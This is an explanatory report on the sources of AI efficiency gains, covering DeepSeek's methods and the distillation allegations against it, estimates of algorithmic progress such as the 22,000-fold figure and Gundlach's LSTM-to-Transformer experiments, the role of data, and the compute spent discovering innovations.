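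DeepSeek now uses Huawei chips routinely. In December it released the software that runs V4.1-Flash on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026) reports that the software already handles large-scale traffic.

Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with the far more complex job of training them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that in June 2026 a group led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for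 the later stages of training V4-Pro, starting from the finished base model.

### Did scarcity force the savings?

A popular explanation is that export limits forced DeepSeek to be efficient. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Some of V3's engineering fits this account well. The four-machine limit and the processing units reserved for communication compensate for the H800's slow connections, and a company with H100s would have had less reason to develop them. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek still cannot buy the compute it needs, and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

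Scarcity is a poor explanation for the largest savings, though. Google developed large mixtures of experts before the export limits existed, when it had more chips than almost anyone. Compressed attention and 8-bit arithmetic reduce costs on an H100 just as they do on an H800. A company with plenty of chips has the same incentive to adopt them, because they let it train a better model on the same budget, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. If every laboratory wants these savings, limits on chips can at most have influenced which ones DeepSeek worked on first. It is hard to test whether DeepSeek would have achieved less with more chips, and Liang's complaint suggests that he did not think so.

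Critics also object that the methods suit particular chips or come from other people. The first objection applies to some of V3's engineering, such as the workaround for the H800's 14-bit sums, which DeepSeek itself called a compromise and asked chipmakers to make unnecessary. Grouped scaling resembles a format that Nvidia had already announced for its next generation of GPUs. V4's method for overlapping communication is more portable. It works at full effect on any chip with at least one byte per second of connection bandwidth for every 6,144 FLOP per second of computing speed, so DeepSeek could move it to Huawei's chips.

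DeepSeek acknowledges in its reports that it borrowed several ideas. It took the idea of predicting several tokens from Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, Muon from Jordan, and the divided design of V4.1 from YOCO, a 2024 proposal in which the upper half of a network reuses the lower half's cache. Compressed attention, the small shared and specialised experts, and group relative policy optimization are DeepSeek's own. The gains from borrowed ideas are no smaller, though others deserve some of the credit. The borrowing also counts against the input-driven account, because laboratories with far more compute had access to the same published ideas, and some had not yet combined them.

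### Did other companies' models supply the data?

A more serious challenge is that DeepSeek may have used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can replace a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, for 3% of the training compute. If DeepSeek learned from American models, part of its apparent efficiency came from compute that other developers had paid for.

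OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid, but it did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and said that DeepSeek had used some of them to have Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning.

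DeepSeek replied to the earlier charge during the review of its *Nature* paper, denying that it had trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained V3's base model on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have acquired some of their knowledge indirectly, but said this was not deliberate. The model card for *DeepSeek-V4* lists public and licensed data and question-and-answer pairs that DeepSeek's research team produced, a small portion of them based on users' inputs, but does not mention other companies' models.

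The evidence suggests that distillation cannot explain most of the savings. V3's low cost comes from the small number of parameters active per token, fast arithmetic and overlapped communication, none of which depends on where the text came from. Answers by other companies' models on the public web were also available to every other developer. For R1, the key evidence is R1-Zero, which improved through rewards alone. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reviewed the R1 paper and told *Nature* that he could not rule out that R1 had used OpenAI's examples, but that other groups' replications suggested the method worked without them.

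Distillation could have had a larger effect on how well the finished models answer questions. V3's fine-tuning set had only 1.5 million examples, so 150,000 good answers would be a substantial addition. Anthropic's accusation came too late to concern V3 or R1, but V4 and V4.1 depend much more on reinforcement learning with graded answers. Outsiders cannot tell how much Claude contributed to those models without access to DeepSeek's data.

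### Rivals' chips, older chips and larger runs

DeepSeek's rivals had the hardware to train V3. American companies could buy the H100, the unrestricted version of DeepSeek's chip, and several owned many more GPUs than DeepSeek. They also had comparable web text, and the checkable problems that R1 learned from were easy to obtain. It is less clear whether rivals had data comparable to V4.1's, because DeepSeek produced much of its later training material itself.

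Slightly older machines could have trained V3. The run averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on each H800, a third of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At a third of their peak, ten thousand A100s, the number High-Flyer had bought by 2021, would have finished in about five weeks. The A100 lacks the kind of 8-bit mode DeepSeek used, so the run might have taken up to twice as long. Much older machines would have been far too slow. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards would have needed more than 100,000 years.

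The savings change with scale in different ways. Eight-bit arithmetic saves at most a factor of two at any scale. Compressed and sparse attention save more as texts get longer, regardless of the size of the training run. Estimates suggest that the advantage of a mixture of experts over an ordinary Transformer grows with training compute. Reasoning training also seems to need a model of a certain size. DeepSeek's early attempts on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the mathematics examination, and it succeeded only after moving to larger ones. Other groups have since obtained gains with small models on easier problems, so the threshold probably depends on how often the base model can already find a right answer.

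## How much of the measured progress remains when compute or data is held fixed?

The compute-equivalent gains described so far each come from a single method or program, and range from about 1.1 times for Muon, in the least favourable comparison, to about 50 times for KataGo. The best-known estimate of the total gain for language models is that a model needs 22,000 times less compute than an equally good model would have needed about a decade earlier. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain appears only in large training runs, and that some of the rest comes from better training text.

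### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for some 230 models from 2012 to 2023. (The first author is Anson Ho of Epoch AI, not the Ho of the diffusion papers.) The models had all predicted text from one or more of three standard collections, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. The group then fitted a formula to the results:

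L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Researchers at DeepMind published this formula for Transformers in 2022. Ho's group added the date to the formula by letting each parameter and each token count for a fixed percentage more every year, so that a billion parameters in 2020 might be as effective as three billion in 2018. The percentage that best fits the data is the measured rate of progress.

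By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is close to a threefold improvement a year, which compounds to roughly 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Compute budgets grew about a millionfold over the same years, so compute accounts for about 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Under a second way of dividing the credit, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% and algorithms for 5–40%.

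Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation "naive". No comparison in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, because nobody in 2014 trained models with anything like today's compute. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

### Labs choose how much data to use

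The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ and that each chooses how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its methods are. A company with excellent methods may train the leading model on a modest amount of text, while a weaker competitor uses more to try to catch up. Models trained on more data would then tend to have worse methods, and the fit would underestimate how much data helps.

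The measured rate of progress is the effect of one year on the loss divided by the effect of more data, so it depends on β, which sets how quickly the loss falls as data grows. Experiments that change only the amount of data put β at about 0.37, while Ho's group estimated it at about 0.04. Cutting the data term of the loss by 9% takes ten times as much text if β is 0.04, but only 1.28 times as much if β is 0.37. A year of research that cuts that term by 9% would therefore count as a tenfold gain with β at 0.04 and a 28% gain with β at 0.37.

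Whitfill concludes that the estimated rate may be about nine times too high. The factor applies to the logarithm, so threefold a year would become about 13% a year, and 22,000 would become about 3. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", and Ho's group attributes its low β to the scale of the models in its dataset. The estimate could also be too low, if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year looked like 16.5% or 93%, depending on which kind of laboratory used more text. The estimate is therefore much less certain, but not necessarily too high. Whitfill proposes experiments in which the researcher, not the laboratory, decides the method and the compute.

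### Higher estimates from benchmark scores

Most later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with scores on 38 tests, which they combined into one scale for 179 models. They gave each model m an ability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

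The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and with a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores about 73%. Because the tests overlap, the scale can be used to compare models that never took the same test.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the resulting estimates. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a sixfold reduction in compute each year, and two alternative calculations give tenfold and twentyfold. Scher's analysis also gives about twentyfold, with a range of 2 to 200. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, has a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That guess includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the 2024 study left out.

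Estimates of this kind are very noisy. Many measure how fast the compute needed to reach a chosen level of ability falls, which leaves only a handful of models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after a similarly capable model, Grok 4, and used about a fifth of its training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a 2022 study of image classifiers, found that the measured speed depends heavily on the chosen level. The compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 0.67 months for 88% accuracy.

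If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs, which is also a reason to doubt that the gains were so large. Epoch AI considers two possible explanations, that much of the progress came from better data and that some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones.

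### Reverting one component at a time

Experiments can test the second explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models on the same public collection of web text, C4, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak, giving the right next token a probability of only about 0.5%.

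| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the input of each block instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | below 1.05 |

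The group found that papers usually report larger gains for a method they propose than later papers report when using it as one of several baselines. The group's own measurements were also lower than the original claims.

The gains from separate improvements don't multiply. Gundlach's group built a "Retro" Transformer with the older normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. The group compares this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it performs worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing parts one by one therefore exaggerates how much each contributed.

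Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern over a longer period when they also trained an LSTM, the standard design for language before the Transformer. At a loss of 5.3, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer together gave a gain of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains would have been 21.7. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 depend somewhat on the method of comparison. They come from curves fitted through many runs, and individual training runs gave 5.9 and 2.7 instead.

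Published estimates for changes the group did not test contribute further factors of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. These bring the total to about 76, or about 1/290 of 22,000.

### Two power laws

The difference between small and large runs may explain the missing factor. An LSTM must store everything it remembers about a text in a fixed-length list of numbers, while a Transformer's attention can draw on every earlier token. To see how the gap between the two architectures grows with compute, Gundlach's group trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. In both families, the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as a power of the training compute C.

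Write the old method's excess loss as a · C^(−α) and the new method's as b · C^(−β). The new method matches the old one when it uses an amount of compute C′ such that

a · C^(−α) = b · C′^(−β)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with C. For example, if a = b, α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the gain is C^0.2, which is 1,000 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 10,000 at 10²⁰. The new method is the same at both scales, but the gain grows because it makes better use of each additional FLOP.

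The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute C as C^0.28, almost doubling with every tenfold increase. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the improvements to the Transformer since 2017 are scale-independent, while the Transformer itself is a scale-dependent advance. The small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would still double the gain over seven tenfold increases in compute.

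Other evidence on exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between Transformers and a hybrid of the two designs.

### How large a model for how much text

The other large scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, rather than a change to the network itself. Training a Transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of text, so a larger model leaves compute for less text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan published a rule that puts most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at nearly the same rate, and trained the Chinchilla model to demonstrate it.

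With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the leading budget of 2023, Kaplan's rule prescribes about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. Chinchilla's rule prescribes about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. DeepMind's formula then predicts these losses:

| Rule | Loss from limited model size | Loss from limited text | Total, with the floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
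| Kaplan | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

The model prescribed by Kaplan's rule is large enough but has seen too little text. A model that follows the Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The two rules prescribe models of roughly equal quality at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ FLOP the Chinchilla rule needs about 18 times less compute for the same loss. The Chinchilla rule requires no new hardware, but it requires much more text and helps little with small models.

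### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended both effects to 2023 budgets. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rule for 3.7 and all the scale-independent changes for 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Both totals are within about a factor of seven of the 2024 figure of 22,000, and better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could explain the difference.

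The weakest part of this calculation is how far it extrapolates. The group tested LSTMs only below 10¹⁷ FLOP and Transformers up to about 10¹⁸, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM measurements. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the project had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s.

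The LSTMs were also not very well tuned. The group searched for the best learning rate at many sizes and checked that two layers did worse than one. But its LSTMs learned from connections reaching back only 32 tokens, and they took most of their other settings from a 2017 paper about small datasets. Researchers have spent years working out how best to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, just as Srećković and colleagues narrowed the gap between gradient descent and Adam. The comparison could also understate the Transformers' advantage, because all the models saw passages of 128 tokens and a Transformer's ability to look far back helps more in longer texts.

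The earlier study by Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 6.6 for 10²². Both estimates are far below the factor of 352, but the formula behind them assumes that a Transformer lowers the loss above the floor by the same percentage at every scale, which leaves almost no room for the gain to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach's group has shown "conclusively" that such scale-free formulas are wrong. The experiments do contradict them at small scale, but how much the gain has grown by the size of a commercial model is still an extrapolation.

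### The choice of baseline

Scale-dependent advances make the speed of progress depend on what one compares with. In the toy case, the gain of the new method over the old one is C^0.2. If a laboratory's budget grows 4.1-fold a year, that gain rises by a third every year:

4.1^0.2 ≈ 1.33

Someone who measures progress against the old method would report steady improvement of 33% a year, even if research had stopped.

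Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a mixture-of-experts Transformer that receives more compute each year. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, even though the mixture-of-experts models are the same in both comparisons.

### Holding the budget fixed

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* removes the effect of growing budgets by calculating the gains for an experimenter who always had 10¹⁸ FLOP, about twice the compute of an AlexNet run. At that fixed budget, efficiency rose 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, compared with 21,400-fold when budgets grew as they actually did. The doubling time is about 13 months with the fixed budget and about 7 with the growing one. The calculation seems to use figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, so the exact values would now be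 different.

Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and without that change, progress at fixed compute would be far slower. Gundlach's group estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress may amount to only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law over the same length of time.

Forethought also argues that scale-dependent advances account for an even larger share of progress than Gundlach's group found. The group counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, a figure it took from earlier papers because such models are hard to train at small scale. Two other studies that Forethought cites found that the gain increases with compute. One measured a sevenfold gain for a run of 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain for a run of 10²⁰. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise Gundlach's total from 3,360 to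 about 12,000, much closer to the 2024 estimate, and scale-independent methods would account for very little of it.

The contributions of compute and ideas are therefore hard to separate. If budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Transformer would have been a good but less dramatic improvement, and Chinchilla's rule would have been nearly useless. If nobody had found either, much of the additional compute would have produced much less. By Gundlach's fit, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would match a Transformer trained with a few times 10¹⁹ FLOP.

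### Better text or better recipes

Gundlach's group kept the training text the same, but an experiment published in September 2026 varied the text as well. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one openly published training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public text collection. The recipes began with GPT-2's and ended with that of OLMo-2, an open model. The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipe and text, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

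At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is again less than the product of the separate gains, 44.

The text improved mostly through better selection. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, starts from a far larger copy of the web and uses a trained classifier to keep the pages likely to improve a model. Most of the collections in between were also selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. So the factor of 12 is not clearly a gain from new inputs, because anyone could download the archive and the classifier is a method. But the classifier can only select good text that already exists, and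 that supply can run out.

The experimenters list several reasons for caution:

- Their models were small. A small model has little room and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.
- Many changes to model recipes since 2019 were not meant to save compute. They keep long runs stable, or make it possible to train larger models and use longer texts at all, and none of that counts in a small experiment.
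- They tuned mainly the learning rate, and some of the gains rest on extrapolated curves.
- Tests of programming or problem-solving would reward different texts, and so give different numbers.

In experiments from a paper Forethought cites, filtering the text helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. At somewhat larger scale, a 2024 study that Gundlach and colleagues discuss found that most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other for runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The study reported a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

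Beren Millidge had argued before this experiment that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. As Epoch AI summarises the argument, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend enormous sums on data, and Surge AI, which sells it, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Microsoft's Phi models were trained largely on synthetic text and did well for their size.

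As with distillation, though, estimates of training compute for models trained on synthetic text usually leave out the larger model that wrote it. Anson Ho finds Millidge's case strong but insufficient, because some studies tried to exclude models that had learned from other models' output and still found very fast progress.

The fixed-data and fixed-compute results account for different parts of the 22,000-fold gain. Better recipes on unchanged text gave a factor of about 4 in the September experiment and 1.33 in Gundlach's comparison of Transformers. Better text may add a factor of around 10 in small runs. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the rest, but only for those who can afford large runs.

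### Equal loss, unequal ability

Experiments with small models can't measure what happens in the leading laboratories, and Anthropic gives much more weight to algorithms in explaining its own models' progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. That is less than three times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

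Kaplan also compared models whose loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was almost the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall ability. OpenAI's models differ more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
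| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but still trails the reasoning models o1 and o3. The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code.

These comparisons are good evidence that the loss misses much of what has recently improved. All the experiments on the Transformer and the LSTM used the loss, so they could not have detected this kind of progress. The comparisons are weaker evidence of progress in algorithms in the narrow sense. The differences must come largely from training after pretraining, where reinforcement learning combines a method with practice problems, programs that check the answers, and additional compute. DeepSeek's V4.1 shows how much of the difference can come from data, since its later training stages introduced no new algorithm.

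The meaning of Kaplan's claim therefore depends on what "algorithmic" includes. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar statement on the same day, contrasting better algorithms with more compute and giving data no separate category. In that usage, better text, better practice problems and reinforcement learning would all count as algorithmic progress. Kaplan's claim would then fit both Millidge's argument and the experiment in which better text contributed more than better recipes. It would contradict the view that compute explains most progress, but not the view that data does.

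Open models allow a rough estimate of how much improvement does not come from lower loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov modelled each one's score on Epoch AI's index of ability as a function of its release date and the perplexity of its base model, which is another way of expressing the loss. At equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace remained at fixed perplexity (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

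Holding perplexity constant does not hold compute or data constant. With each new model, developers may have used more compute for reinforcement learning and bought or generated more practice problems. Nobody has published an equivalent of Gundlach's experiment for reinforcement learning, which would compare an old method and a new one using the same problems and the same amount of compute.

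## How much compute did it take to find these ideas?

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a method saves once people have it, but leaves out the compute used in experiments to find it. If researchers needed a thousand trial runs to discover a technique that halves the compute needed for training, a defender of the input-driven account could argue that the idea came from compute too. AlexNet is a modest example, since Krizhevsky's year of adjustments could have used up to 65 times the compute of one training run.

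### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, collected 36 pretraining methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those inherited from the models' predecessors. For each method, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. Barnett also recorded the speed of the machines in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second.

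The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its authors trained every model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, which together can do about 85 TFLOP/s:

4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (8.5 × 10¹³ per second) ≈ 470,000 seconds ≈ 5.5 days

Programs rarely run at full speed. At a third of full speed, which DeepSeek achieved with V3, the same experiments would take a little over two weeks. Eight H100s at full speed would take less than an hour and a half.

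| Innovation | Year | Experiment compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among GPUs | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | unknown |
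| DeepSeek's compressed attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | unknown |
| Meta's prediction of several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown |

Nine of the 36 methods, including ZeRO, took almost no FLOP to test. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model. Some still needed many GPUs for a short time. One method for spreading a model over a cluster was developed on machines about 5,600 times as fast as the Transformer team's.

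For the other 27 methods, experiment compute grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have spent more money. The compute budgets of notable models grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year. Over five years, 2.53-fold growth multiplies compute by about 100, and 4.1-fold growth by more than 1,100. Published ideas therefore apparently take less compute to test than they used to, relative to the training runs that use them.

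Barnett then asked how many of these methods researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have fitted within the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and about half on eight H100s. The first share drops to around 40% without the nine methods that needed almost no FLOP. The second is probably too high, because 13 methods have no hardware figure and nine of those took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. In principle, eight H100s could have run even the experiments on DeepSeek's compressed attention, but that would have taken more than seven months at full speed.

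The catalogue counts only the experiments reported in the final papers. It omits failed attempts, the earlier work each idea built on and most later full-scale tests, so its totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. Researchers with smaller budgets might have found the same ideas with smaller tests, so the ideas may have required less compute than these totals. The catalogue also leaves out closed laboratories' unpublished methods and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind R1.

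V3's $5.6 million covers only its final training run, and the compute it leaves out could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Chinese companies seem to have similar ratios. If V3's final run was also a tenth of the total, its research and development compute would have cost about $56 million, with much of that going to ideas that never reached a paper.

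### The best-known cases

Barnett's list includes some methods related to those in the earlier cases, such as AdamW and RMSNorm, but not residual connections, batch normalization, Adam, diffusion or AlphaGo. The network sizes and training lengths in the original papers allow rough compute estimates for these five.

| Method | Small tests (FLOP) | Large demonstrations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2014 | 6 × 10¹⁴ per run, on CIFAR-10 | none |
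| Batch normalization, 2015 | 2 × 10¹², on handwritten digits | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Residual connections, 2015 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷, on CIFAR-10 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Diffusion, 2020 | 3 × 10¹⁹, on CIFAR-10 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | none | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

Adam probably took the least compute to find. The largest network in Kingma and Ba's experiments was a small convolutional one, and they could have trained it 500 times, trying each optimizer at many settings, for less compute than one AlexNet run. AdamW, a later refinement of Adam, used as much as 38 AlexNet runs.

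Much of the compute in the batch normalization experiments went to training a model without it. Ioffe and Szegedy compared five versions of Inception on ImageNet, and four of them reached the target accuracy. The table counts the training steps those four needed to get there, and almost two thirds of the steps belonged to the version without batch normalization. A fair comparison requires a well-trained baseline, which takes more compute because the baseline is by definition the less efficient method.

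Kaiming He's group trained all the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2015 paper, including one with 1,202 layers, with about half the compute of AlexNet. Those networks were enough to show both that deep plain networks degrade and that the group's method fixes this. The ImageNet networks took more than 150 times as much compute. In Ho, Jain and Abbeel's diffusion work, the six ablation variants would have occupied one TPU machine for less than three days, while the four models of large images needed it for about a month. Both groups needed only a small part of their compute to find out that the idea worked, and used the rest to show that it worked on the larger images that other people cared about.

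AlphaGo's compute can't be divided in this way because DeepMind's 2016 paper describes one full-size system. The estimate covers only the final networks, which trained on 50 GPUs for about a month. It excludes the networks that DeepMind tried and dropped, and the matches it played to compare versions. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, far more than any other case from before 2020, though KataGo later showed that the same approach could work with much less compute.

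In these five cases, every total except AlphaGo Zero's is below the compute used to train GPT-2. By Barnett's figures, though, DeepSeek's tests of its small experts, compressed attention, balancing method and version of multi-token prediction add up to about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than 10,000 times the residual networks' total and about a seventh of the compute used for V3's final run.

### Did the largest advances need large machines?

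*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the biggest advances depend on scale. It classifies the Transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention as scale-dependent, and layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing ordinary attention, as scale-independent. It puts the compute-equivalent gain at 20 to 50 for the Transformer and about 7 for mixture of experts.

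Josephson (2025), one of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He argues that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to such advances. If he is right, a laboratory without large machines can find only the minor improvements.

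The team's own experiments offer little support for this. The team trained small versions of GPT-2 (the larger had about 165 million parameters) with and without particular methods. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together cut the compute needed to reach a given loss about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, in which all the heads of a layer share one set of keys and values, was the only scale-dependent method they tested, and it brought no gain in training.

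Critics replied that the experiments mostly confirm that some improvements are visible at small scale, which nobody disputes. Multi-query attention is meant to save memory when the model generates text, not to lower the loss, and the saving can be calculated in advance. In a model with 128 heads of 128 numbers each, it stores 256 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768. The critics also pointed out that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below today's largest training runs.

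The critics are right about the Transformer, and the paper's own estimate supports them. Sanderson and colleagues derived the lower figure of 20 by comparing a Transformer that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train with an older translation system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. That Transformer used as much compute as seven AlexNet runs, so one machine was enough to show a twentyfold gain. The paper is also more careful than Josephson's article, because it allows that people may first identify a scale-dependent advance in a small experiment and claims only that the largest benefits come later.

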